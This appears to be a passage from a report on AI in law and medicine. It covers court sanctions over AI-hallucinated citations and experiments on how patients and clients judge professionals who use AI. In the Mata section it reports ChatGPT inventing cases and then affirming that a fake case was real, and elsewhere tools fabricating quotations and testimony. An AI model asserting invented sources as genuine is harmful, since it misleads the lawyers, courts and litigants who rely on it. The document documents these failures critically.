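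Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of them. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz had looked for one case, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and failed to find it. He later testified that he thought the missing cases might be unpublished or hard to get.

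In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the cases. LoDuca got an extra week by claiming to be on holiday, but it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April, LoDuca filed excerpts that had come from ChatGPT. The invented Varghese decision starts with a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by a different man who was refused a seat on an overbooked flight. Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it said yes. He did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, after Castel had raised the possibility of sanctions.

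Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, by avoiding the truth and then misleading him, and wrote that an early admission would have made the case look quite different. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm at first listed three of the invented opinions as authorities in their own brief, but caught the mistake themselves.

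### How many cases there are

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled that in 2023 he had expected the publicity to stop lawyers from making similar mistakes. The mistakes continued. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, tracks decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The table combines Charlotin's totals on two dates with totals that Willison, MPR News (2025) and the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) took from the database on other dates.

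| Date | Decisions listed worldwide | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | 2.0 |
| Late January 2026 | 979 | 3.9 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Vaquill AI also counted the US decisions that involved a lawyer and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US decisions (59%). Many of them cannot afford a lawyer or a subscription to a legal database, and they may have nobody to warn them that a cited case looks wrong.

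Many entries in the database record only a warning, and some record no penalty at all, so the total is not a count of sanctions. Of the 587 US entries involving a lawyer, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment. The database also contains a few duplicates. In January 2026, Charlotin listed what appears to be one Maryland dispute twice, under two spellings of the defendant's name.

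The database's omissions matter more, because an invented citation enters it only if somebody notices the citation, a court discusses it in a decision and Charlotin hears about the decision. If the parties settle first, the citation will probably never be recorded. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were many more cases than he had found.

These figures also cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain fakes, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. AI use among Texas lawyers roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026, according to their state bar, while US decisions on fakes filed by lawyers rose about 26-fold. More lawyers using AI cannot explain a rise that large. Lawyers who already used AI may now use it for more of their work, and judges and opponents have probably become better at spotting fakes, so the risk in any one filing could have risen or fallen.

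### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, published at Stanford, Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices responsible, 65 were solo practices and 51 had 2 to 25 lawyers, together making up 90% of the total. Two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

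Small firms' large share of the cases does not seem to result from greater use of AI, since surveys suggest that large firms have adopted it faster. The 90% figure also does not show that small-firm lawyers are more careless, because small practices dominate the American legal profession and Pfefferkorn did not compare their share of the cases with their share of all court filings. But these lawyers do have fewer colleagues to check a draft and, like Schwartz, may have poorer access to case law.

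Only 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Vaquill AI later counted 117 entries that named a tool. About 57 of them mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. A firm that banned only ChatGPT would therefore miss many of these cases.

### Why nobody checked

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, shows how checking can fail on both sides of a lawsuit. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the Mississippi city over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a local lawyer who also signed them. The city's briefs cited four cases that did not exist, and Withers's cited two. Judge Sharion Aycock discovered this when she could not find the cases. All four lawyers first learned from her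 that their own briefs cited invented cases, so neither side had alerted the other.

Kathryn Williams, for the city, had used AI for research, and Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, had used a drafting program called First Drafts. Neither had checked the results. Wilson said she had not known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did not believe her. Two months after the hearing, Wilson filed two documents containing invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. The two local lawyers admitted they had not read the briefs they signed and said they did not know their colleagues were using AI.

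Aycock cancelled the trial set for March 2026. In June she removed all four of the lawyers representing Withers and the city, and barred Wilson and Williams from appearing in the district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* reports that she also fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and referred them to the bar.

Extra signatures give little protection if the other signers all rely on the person who wrote the draft. In February 2026 the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed a brief in a patent case had broken Rule 11. Under this federal rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The judge fined the lawyer who wrote the brief $5,000 and partners who had signed it without checking it $3,000 each, according to Data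 Privacy and Security Insider. One of the partners was on a family holiday when the brief was filed.

Sometimes the draft arrives too late for a proper check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The late delivery did not excuse him from his duty to check, though it may have helped him avoid the fine, and accepting the blame may have helped just as much.

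Other lawyers don't check citations because they trust the tool. In January 2026 a Pennsylvania judge ordered a lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal services nonprofit over eight invented citations that came from a leading legal research product, according to Mealey's' *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). A second lawyer had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers, as Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports. Legal research products had hallucinated in tests, so lawyers using them still needed to open the cases.

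In Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey (June 2025), the High Court in England dealt with two cases together. In the Ayinde case, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI tools. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. It also warned that guidance to lawyers would not be enough on its own.

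### Real cases with false quotations

A lawyer can confirm that every cited case exists and still mislead the court. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), judges on the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit grew suspicious partly because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Westlaw's AI tool. Steven Howe, who wrote the brief, was representing John Farris at public expense in Farris's appeal against his prison sentence.

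The judges found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although the sources were real. The brief also said that the court had reversed a harsher sentencing calculation in an earlier case, United States v. Washington, but the court had upheld that calculation. Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. He had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career.

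He had spent those six hours adding to the draft without adequately checking it. Reading the Washington decision would have exposed the error. The judges thanked him for his candour, but they refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer prepared new briefs.

Searching a case-law database doesn't catch facts that AI has made up. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Someone has to compare the brief with the trial record to catch false testimony like this.

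### Why spot checks fail

A busy lawyer might check a sample of the citations and assume that the rest are fine. Suppose a brief has 40 citations, two of them invented, and she checks ten at random. The first fake escapes if it is among the 30 she doesn't check, which has a probability of 30/40. If it does, 29 of the other 39 citations are also unchecked, so the second escapes with probability 29/39. The chance that both escape is:

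(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56

She has checked a quarter of the brief, but more often than not she will find nothing wrong.

| Citations checked, out of 40 | Chance that both fakes escape |
|---|---|
| 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 30 | 6% |
| 39 | 0% |

If eight of 40 citations were fake, a spot check of ten would miss all eight only about 8% of the time. As AI tools invent fewer citations, such a check becomes less likely to catch any of them.

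The calculation assumes that she picks citations at random and recognises a fake when she checks it. She would be more likely to find a fake if she started with cases she doesn't recognise, and less likely if she looked up only the famous ones. She would probably spot an invented case, but probably not a false quotation from a real one. Sampling can reasonably estimate the quality of a large batch of documents, but one fake can be enough to get a lawyer sanctioned. Checking all 40 citations would take 80 minutes at two minutes each.

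### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges can also be misled, or use AI carelessly themselves. Charlotin's list for January 2026 includes Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao, a case from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India with four invented precedents, and lists a judge as the person who used AI. Such entries are rare. In the United States, only about 20 entries involve neither a lawyer nor a person representing themselves, and those also include experts and prosecutors.

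An invented case in a judge's order may do more damage than one in a brief. The other side can challenge a brief before the judge rules, but an order may already bind the parties by the time somebody notices the mistake. Other lawyers may also cite the order, and would have good reason to trust it.

### Have penalties and rules helped?

Most financial penalties are modest. In Vaquill AI's count, the median payment in US cases involving lawyers was $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees. The largest was about $110,000, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the magistrate judge called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". The filings had been "corrected" by deleting the fake cases but keeping the statements of law those cases were supposed to support,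 which the court called a cover-up. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) contrasts this with an Oregon firm that admitted its error at once and satisfied the court.

Courts often reduce the penalty for lawyers who are honest. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They must also disclose any use of AI in their filings there for two years, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. The court wrote that they might have received a lighter penalty if they had admitted the errors sooner. This leniency gives lawyers a reason to admit fake citations quickly, but only after the court has received them.

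Firm policies have not always worked either. The Ninth Circuit lawyers blamed brief writers who had probably used AI without permission. Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his own firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had trained over 200 staff and had rules on using AI. When told that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not sanction the firm.

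Fee awards can compensate the people who find invented citations. A New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Some judges have also begun to criticise lawyers who miss an opponent's false citations. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who had not pointed out the false citations, ABA Journal reports.

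Opposing lawyers can catch invented citations quickly. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), the defendants identified fictitious citations five days after the plaintiffs filed them. But in *Withers* neither side flagged the problem, and someone without a lawyer may not know how to check.

A judge can also end the case by ruling against the side that filed fake citations. Judge Katherine Polk Failla did this in New York in February 2026 after a lawyer repeatedly filed false citations, according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026). This stops the lawyer from filing more of them in that case, but the client loses the case and may have to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

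Florida now requires court filings to verify that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. This wording is more specific than Rule 11's "reasonable inquiry" and might remind a conscientious lawyer to check. It will do less to stop lawyers who sign without reading, because they can sign the new statement the same way. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it.

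A requirement to file copies of the cases is harder to ignore. In January 2026 a Montana judge ordered a man representing himself to file a paper copy of every authority he cited. Even this can fail, since the lawyers in Mata responded to a similar order with text from ChatGPT. In Farris, the Sixth Circuit required Howe's copies to come from Westlaw or LexisNexis.

Automatic citation checkers avoid the sampling problem because software can look up every citation. In a Kansas case where the court had not established whether a brief contained hallucinations, PelAIkan, a checker built by Charlotin, identified at least two. It also flagged several misrepresentations, though these are much harder to detect than invented cases. However, a lawyer who sees that every citation has passed may be even less inclined to read the cases.

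The database gives no sign that any of these measures has reduced the number of fakes, but it could not show a modest success either. If a rule halved the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented citations while the number of AI-assisted filings tripled, the total number with fakes would still rise by half. A better test would be to randomly sample filings from before and after the rule change in Florida, and from the same periods in a state without such a rule, and check every citation. That would also count the fakes that judges and opposing lawyers had missed.

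## How do patients and clients react when they learn that AI was used?

People usually rate a doctor somewhat lower after learning that the doctor uses AI. This drop is smaller or absent when the AI only highlights features in a scan, or when the doctor judges the case before looking at the AI's suggestion. Most of the evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, and in some of these studies, people's trust changed more than their willingness to follow the advice. In one set of legal experiments, lay people were at least as willing to act on an LLM's advice as on a lawyer's.

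### Advertisements for family doctors

Researchers usually measure the AI-use penalty with vignette experiments, in which people rate invented situations that differ in only one respect. Researchers assign the versions at random, so a clear difference in the ratings is likely to come from the wording rather than from differences between the readers.

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults a fictitious advertisement for a family doctor. One version did not mention AI. The other three described the doctor as using AI for administration, for diagnosis or for treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

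| Average rating | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Any mention of AI lowered all four ratings, even when the doctor used it only for administration. The differences between administration, diagnosis and treatment were small enough to be due to chance, but people may not object to all three equally. Willingness to make an appointment fell by 0.29 points for administration and by about 0.45 for diagnosis or treatment, and a larger experiment might have confirmed that gap.

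Psychologists often compare effects across different scales using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). Here *d* ranged from 0.16, for the perceived competence of a doctor who used AI for administration, to 0.41, for willingness to book an appointment with one who used it for treatment. If we picked one person at random from the group that saw no mention of AI and one from the group that saw AI used for treatment, the first would be keener to book about 61% of the time, assuming bell-shaped ratings, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. A *d* of 0.16 would correspond to about 55%.

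Reis and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small. Doctors who used AI still scored above the middle of the scale on every measure, though only just above it for willingness to make an appointment.

### Silence or "never"

In the group's next experiment, reported in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,030 US adults three advertisements for doctors. Half of the participants saw advertisements stating that the practice used AI tools for diagnostics and therapy, while the other half saw advertisements stating that it never did.

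People rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were less willing to book an appointment, recommend the doctor or follow the treatment plan, and more likely to want a second opinion. They also would not travel as far, wait as long or pay as much to see the doctor. The doctor's age, sex and race made no clear difference to these results.

The researchers reported effect sizes as partial eta squared (η²), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the AI statement explains once other factors in the experiment are set aside. It was 0.04 for warmth, 0.05 for competence and 0.07 for willingness to book. An effect that explains 7% of the variation sounds negligible, but for two groups of equal size it can be converted:

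d ≈ 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²))

This gives an effect size (*d*) of about 0.4 for warmth, 0.5 for competence and 0.55 for appointments. The last two effects are larger than any in the 2025 experiment.

The two experiments had different control groups, so their results don't show that the public turned against AI between them. When an advertisement doesn't mention AI, some readers may assume that the doctor uses it like everybody else, which would narrow the gap. Reis and colleagues chose "never" to remove this ambiguity. But the word may also appeal to people who had no concerns about AI, much as "no artificial colours" can sell a food to people who had not been worrying about colours.

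Suppose, as an invented example, that people rate a doctor who uses AI at 3.2, one who does not mention it at 3.6, and one who never uses it at 3.8. An experiment with a silent control group would find a penalty of 0.4 points, and one with a "never" group would find 0.6, even though the doctor who uses AI is rated the same in both. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 experiment included all three versions, so they can't show how much of the larger gap is a reward for abstaining. They also used different scales and different numbers of advertisements. The 2025 result is the relevant one for a doctor deciding whether to mention AI in an advertisement. The 2026 result is closer to a patient's choice between an AI clinic and one that advertises itself as AI-free.

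### Are younger people more sceptical?

In the 2026 experiment, the penalty was larger among people under 45 on every measure except the wish for a second opinion. Reis and colleagues suggest that younger people know AI better and so are more aware of its faults. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance or correct for the number of comparisons they made, so it needs repeating.

Similarly, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that in a national survey, 45% of adults under 30 expected AI to make patients' outcomes worse, up from 29% in 2022. Among those aged 65 and over, 26% expected this. But Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical software, found in its survey *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension* that patients aged 55 and over were generally less comfortable than younger ones with AI that answers emails,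 transcribes consultations or helps with insurance paperwork. Younger people may be comfortable with AI doing clerical work but wary of it in diagnosis, though the surveys differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### What the AI does, and when the doctor looks at it

The advertisements did not describe how the doctor used AI in a consultation. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany on how different uses affect patients' trust. Participants imagined four visits to an eye doctor, including a routine check for damage from diabetes and an emergency with a detached retina. The doctor worked without AI in one version. In another, the AI marked features in the images of the eye (descriptive support), and in a third it also suggested a diagnosis (diagnostic support). The doctor always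 made the final decision.

In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the decision averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. Only the drop with diagnostic support was statistically significant. People were also more likely to feel that a doctor with diagnostic support would overlook their individual circumstances, a worry psychologists call uniqueness neglect. This result was weaker, and it was no longer significant when the analysis included people who had misremembered what the AI did.

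Some participants wrote that they wanted the doctor to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The second experiment, with 570 people, therefore also varied when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision (1–7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Marked images, seen from the start | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Marked images, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
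| Suggested diagnosis, seen from the start | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

In this experiment, an AI-suggested diagnosis lowered trust only when the doctor saw it before giving an opinion. Images marked by AI raised trust slightly above the level for a doctor who didn't use AI.

People in Germany did not judge a doctor less favourably for using AI-marked images, but people in the United States did when AI was used only for administration. Differences between the countries and samples may explain this, as may the information people received. The eye doctor's patient learns what the software did and sees the doctor interpret its output. Someone reading a family doctor's advertisement learns only that the doctor thinks AI is worth advertising.

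Participants worried that a wrong AI suggestion would sway the doctor, an effect known as automation bias. The experiments on doctors' judgement justify that worry, but they give less support to the remedy of asking doctors to judge a case before they see the AI's advice. CORA's wrong advice still swayed doctors who had answered first, so the remedy may reassure patients more than it protects them.

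The participants were about 25 years old on average and around 70% were women, whereas glaucoma, the subject of one of the four visits, mostly affects older people. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded 189 of 850 respondents because they could not correctly say how the doctor had used AI. Including them barely changed the results, but more than one in five people missed this when reading a short text, so patients in a real consultation may miss it too.

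### How good the AI is, and whether a clinician is there

Patients may care more about whether a tool works than about who operates it. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. Each person made six choices, each between two visits. In every visit, AI made an initial diagnosis from a photograph, but six features varied at random, including the AI's accuracy and whether a clinician was present.

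With this design, called a conjoint experiment, researchers can estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a visit, averaged over the other features. A clinician's presence raised the chance of a visit being chosen by 18.4 percentage points. Since people chose half of the visits on offer, they must have picked about 59% of those with a clinician and 41% of those without.

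| Feature | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
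| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator | Not approved | +11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US hospital | Not certified | +11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but the headline of the University of Michigan's press release on the study, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, emphasizes the doctor's presence instead.

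Both readings have some support, because the effect of performance depends on the starting point. The 32.5-point difference is between an AI that is better than a specialist and one that is worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly install. If the AI is already as good as a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician in the room. A hospital with such an AI would please patients more by adding a clinician than by buying a better AI, but a hospital whose AI is worse than a general practitioner would do best to replace it.

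Real patients seldom get a table of the AI's features. They can see whether a doctor is present, but they are rarely told how accurate the tool is. The experiment also can't show how many people would have preferred a visit without AI, because every visit in it used AI.

### When the AI disagrees with the doctor

None of the German participants learned whether the AI had agreed with the eye doctor. A study led by Penn State University researchers looked at how patients react when they do. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes how 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

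Participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible when CareBot agreed with it. When CareBot disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr Alex human-like. Disagreement created the most uncertainty among participants who believed machines are more accurate and objective than people.

The experiment was small, and its "doctor" was software, so the results apply most directly to online consultations. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a study protocol that reviews earlier work, notes that patients react badly when AI and clinicians conflict.

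This reaction could discourage doctors from telling patients when an AI disagreed with them, which is when a second opinion is most useful because it may catch a mistake. Agreement can also be very weak evidence that the doctor is right. In Everett's trial, for example, GPT-4 repeated diagnoses it had just read. Such agreement would give a patient no good reason to trust the doctor more.

S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that doctors explain why the AI might disagree with them, for instance because its data came mostly from white Western patients and the person being treated is not white or Western. His colleague Cheng Chen suggests a softer approach, in which the doctor says a tool has highlighted a few points worth exploring together. That might preserve trust, but a patient could leave without realising that the AI had disagreed.

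### One in four comfortable, or more than half?

Two surveys published in late 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that only about a quarter of US adults were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which over half were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, even though this is a more drastic use.

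The Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults, conducted in June 2026, falls between the two and helps to explain the difference.

| Survey | What the question described | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Handler and colleagues | Healthcare providers using AI | About 25% |
| Pew | A provider relying on AI for diagnosis and treatment | 30% |
| Gallup | AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that a clinician can review and override | Over 50% |

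One possible explanation for the contradiction is that Handler's survey had a middle option, and nearly a third of respondents were neutral. If they had all counted as comfortable, the total would have been almost 60%, and there would be no contradiction. But in Pew's survey, only 10% were unsure and 60% said they would be uncomfortable, which suggests that not all of Handler's neutral respondents would have said they were comfortable.

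The promise of human control probably explains more of the gap. Gallup told respondents that a clinician could overrule the AI. Handler's question did not specify this, and Pew's phrase "relied on" may have led respondents to imagine a doctor who does what the software recommends. Someone could answer "uncomfortable" to Pew and "comfortable" to Gallup without contradicting themselves. Different samples may also account for some of the gap.

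The same respondents' answers to Pew's other questions varied with the task and the level of supervision. For translating health information, 52% accepted AI with human review and another 26% accepted it without review. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that more than half were open to AI analysing scans and laboratory results under a professional's supervision. For insurance decisions, 46% wanted no AI.

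People can accept AI in healthcare without expecting it to improve their relationship with their doctor. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 47% of adults expected AI to make relationships between patients and doctors worse, while 10% expected it to make them better. In the Pew survey, 43% of higher-income adults were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults.

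### Patients who use AI themselves

About a third of the people in Handler's survey had used AI for their own healthcare, and they viewed it far more favourably than the others did. Of these users, 36.6% put a lot or a great deal of trust in AI's reading of scans and laboratory tests, compared with 10.4% of everyone else. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't show whether using AI increases trust or people who already trust AI are more likely to try it. Education could also explain some of the difference, since 46.5% of graduates had used AI for healthcare, compared with 22.9% of people who had only finished high school.

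These figures measure trust in AI, which can rise without trust in the doctor falling. Across the whole survey, 88.4% thought a healthcare provider would be better than a chatbot at helping them understand their care plan. Still, a patient who arrives with a chatbot's opinion is in much the same position as the participants who heard from CareBot. The Penn State results make it plausible that the patient would trust the doctor more if the chatbot agreed with the doctor, and less if it disagreed. But in that experiment the second opinion came through the doctor, and a patient may judge a doctor differently for disagreeing with advice the doctor never asked for.

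### Messages that AI helped to write

Researchers can use written replies to separate what people think of the text from what they think of its author. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, with members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system. Participants read replies to messages from invented patients, on subjects ranging from a repeat prescription to a possible cancer. An AI wrote some of the replies and a human wrote others, and the label at the end of the reply also varied.

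Participants were more satisfied with the AI's drafts than with replies written by staff, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by only about 0.1 points. On these numbers, a clinic that used AI drafts and disclosed it would still have more satisfied patients than one whose staff wrote every reply. The AI's replies tended to be longer, though, and doctors who shortened them might lose some of this advantage. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether a reply is medically right.

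When asked directly, patients seem fairly relaxed about some uses of AI. In a Wolters Kluwer survey, 63% approved of clinicians using AI to answer patients' emails and 73% approved of ambient scribes. The company has a commercial interest in such results, but they fit Pew's finding that people accept AI more readily for some tasks than for others.

### What other doctors think

Clinicians can judge doctors who use AI more harshly than patients do. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians to rate an invented doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 for a doctor who did not use generative AI, 4.99 for one who used it only to verify a decision, and 3.79 for one who used it as the main tool for making decisions.

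The largest gap, of more than two points, is much larger than the 0.3 points by which German participants lowered their trust when the eye doctor saw a suggested diagnosis from the start. The two situations differ, though, because the eye doctor still reviewed the images and drew a conclusion. Both groups reacted better when the doctor's own judgement came first, but clinicians still took off almost a full point for checking a decision with AI, while patients took off nothing.

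A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to hide AI use from colleagues or to ignore the AI's advice. Ignoring it could harm patients, since doctors already tend not to follow good AI advice.

### Legal advice from a lawyer or an LLM

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 288 lay people, who read legal advice written by either a lawyer or an LLM. When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on the LLM's advice, a result that a second experiment confirmed. When they knew the source, they were about equally willing to act on either. In the third experiment, participants did better than chance at telling the two kinds of advice apart, but were far from perfect.

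As with patients' messages, people liked the AI's text. Learning who wrote it removed some or all of its advantage, but did not make people clearly prefer the human's version in either case.

People's willingness to act on legal advice doesn't show that it is good, because lay readers can't easily tell whether the law in it is correct. The law students in Schwarcz's trial wrote more clearly with AI but did not become reliably more accurate, and a client who judges advice by its clarity would be persuaded by good and bad advice alike. If people are as ready to follow an LLM as a lawyer, some will not consult a lawyer at all. That may help those who could never have afforded one, but it may also lead to more court filings that cite invented cases. Most such filings already come from people representing themselves.

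The experiments compared a lawyer with an LLM, and did not test how clients regard a lawyer who uses one. The medical findings may not apply to such lawyers. Patients worry that AI will overlook what is particular about them, and a client in a custody dispute may feel the same. A company that pays by the hour for a review of 10,000 contracts may prefer that the firm use AI. Clients also worry, as few patients do, about paying a lawyer's rates for a machine's work. An advertisement experiment like those of Reis and colleagues would be easy to run with law firms. Ideally, it would state the price and have separate versions for drafting, research and advice.

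### From ratings to behaviour

When people rate an invented doctor, a sentence about AI stands out because they otherwise have only a name, a photograph and a few lines of text. Real patients also know how long the wait is, whether their insurance covers the visit and how the doctor treated them last time. Reis and colleagues accept that this extra information may reduce the weight patients give to AI use.

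Existing relationships seem especially important. In focus groups described in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology. Those who had known their doctors for years based their trust on that experience. These answers suggest that the penalty for using AI mainly affects doctors whom patients have not met, though people do not always predict their own reactions well.

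The German experiments suggest that people may trust a decision less and still be willing to act on it. In the first, a diagnosis suggested by AI lowered trust but had no clear effect on willingness to follow the advice. In the second, it lowered willingness compared with marked images, but not clearly compared with no AI. Every invented visit ended with a worrying result, and a person who might be losing her sight will probably accept treatment even if she dislikes how the doctor reached the diagnosis. People might react differently to being told that nothing is wrong. Willingness was also high in every group, which left little room for differences to show.

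Resistance to AI sometimes persists when researchers measure actual choices. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* cites work by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis by a human provider and only 26% for one by an AI. The AI in that study replaced the human, the arrangement people like least in surveys, so the gap probably overstates how many patients would avoid a doctor who uses AI.

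Data from real clinics can understate patients' negative reactions to learning that AI was used. Patients in the Penda trial were equally satisfied with and without AI, but they did not know which group their clinician was in. A clinic could measure these reactions by randomly varying what it tells new patients about its AI tools and comparing how many come back, collect their prescriptions or seek a second opinion.

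Many patients cannot react because nobody has told them that their doctor uses AI. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of US adults consider it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about AI use. According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, patients also react badly when AI use is not disclosed. A doctor who does not disclose it avoids the negative reaction found in the advertisement experiments, but risks a different one if the patient finds out later.

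## Must professionals disclose AI use, and does confidentiality survive it?

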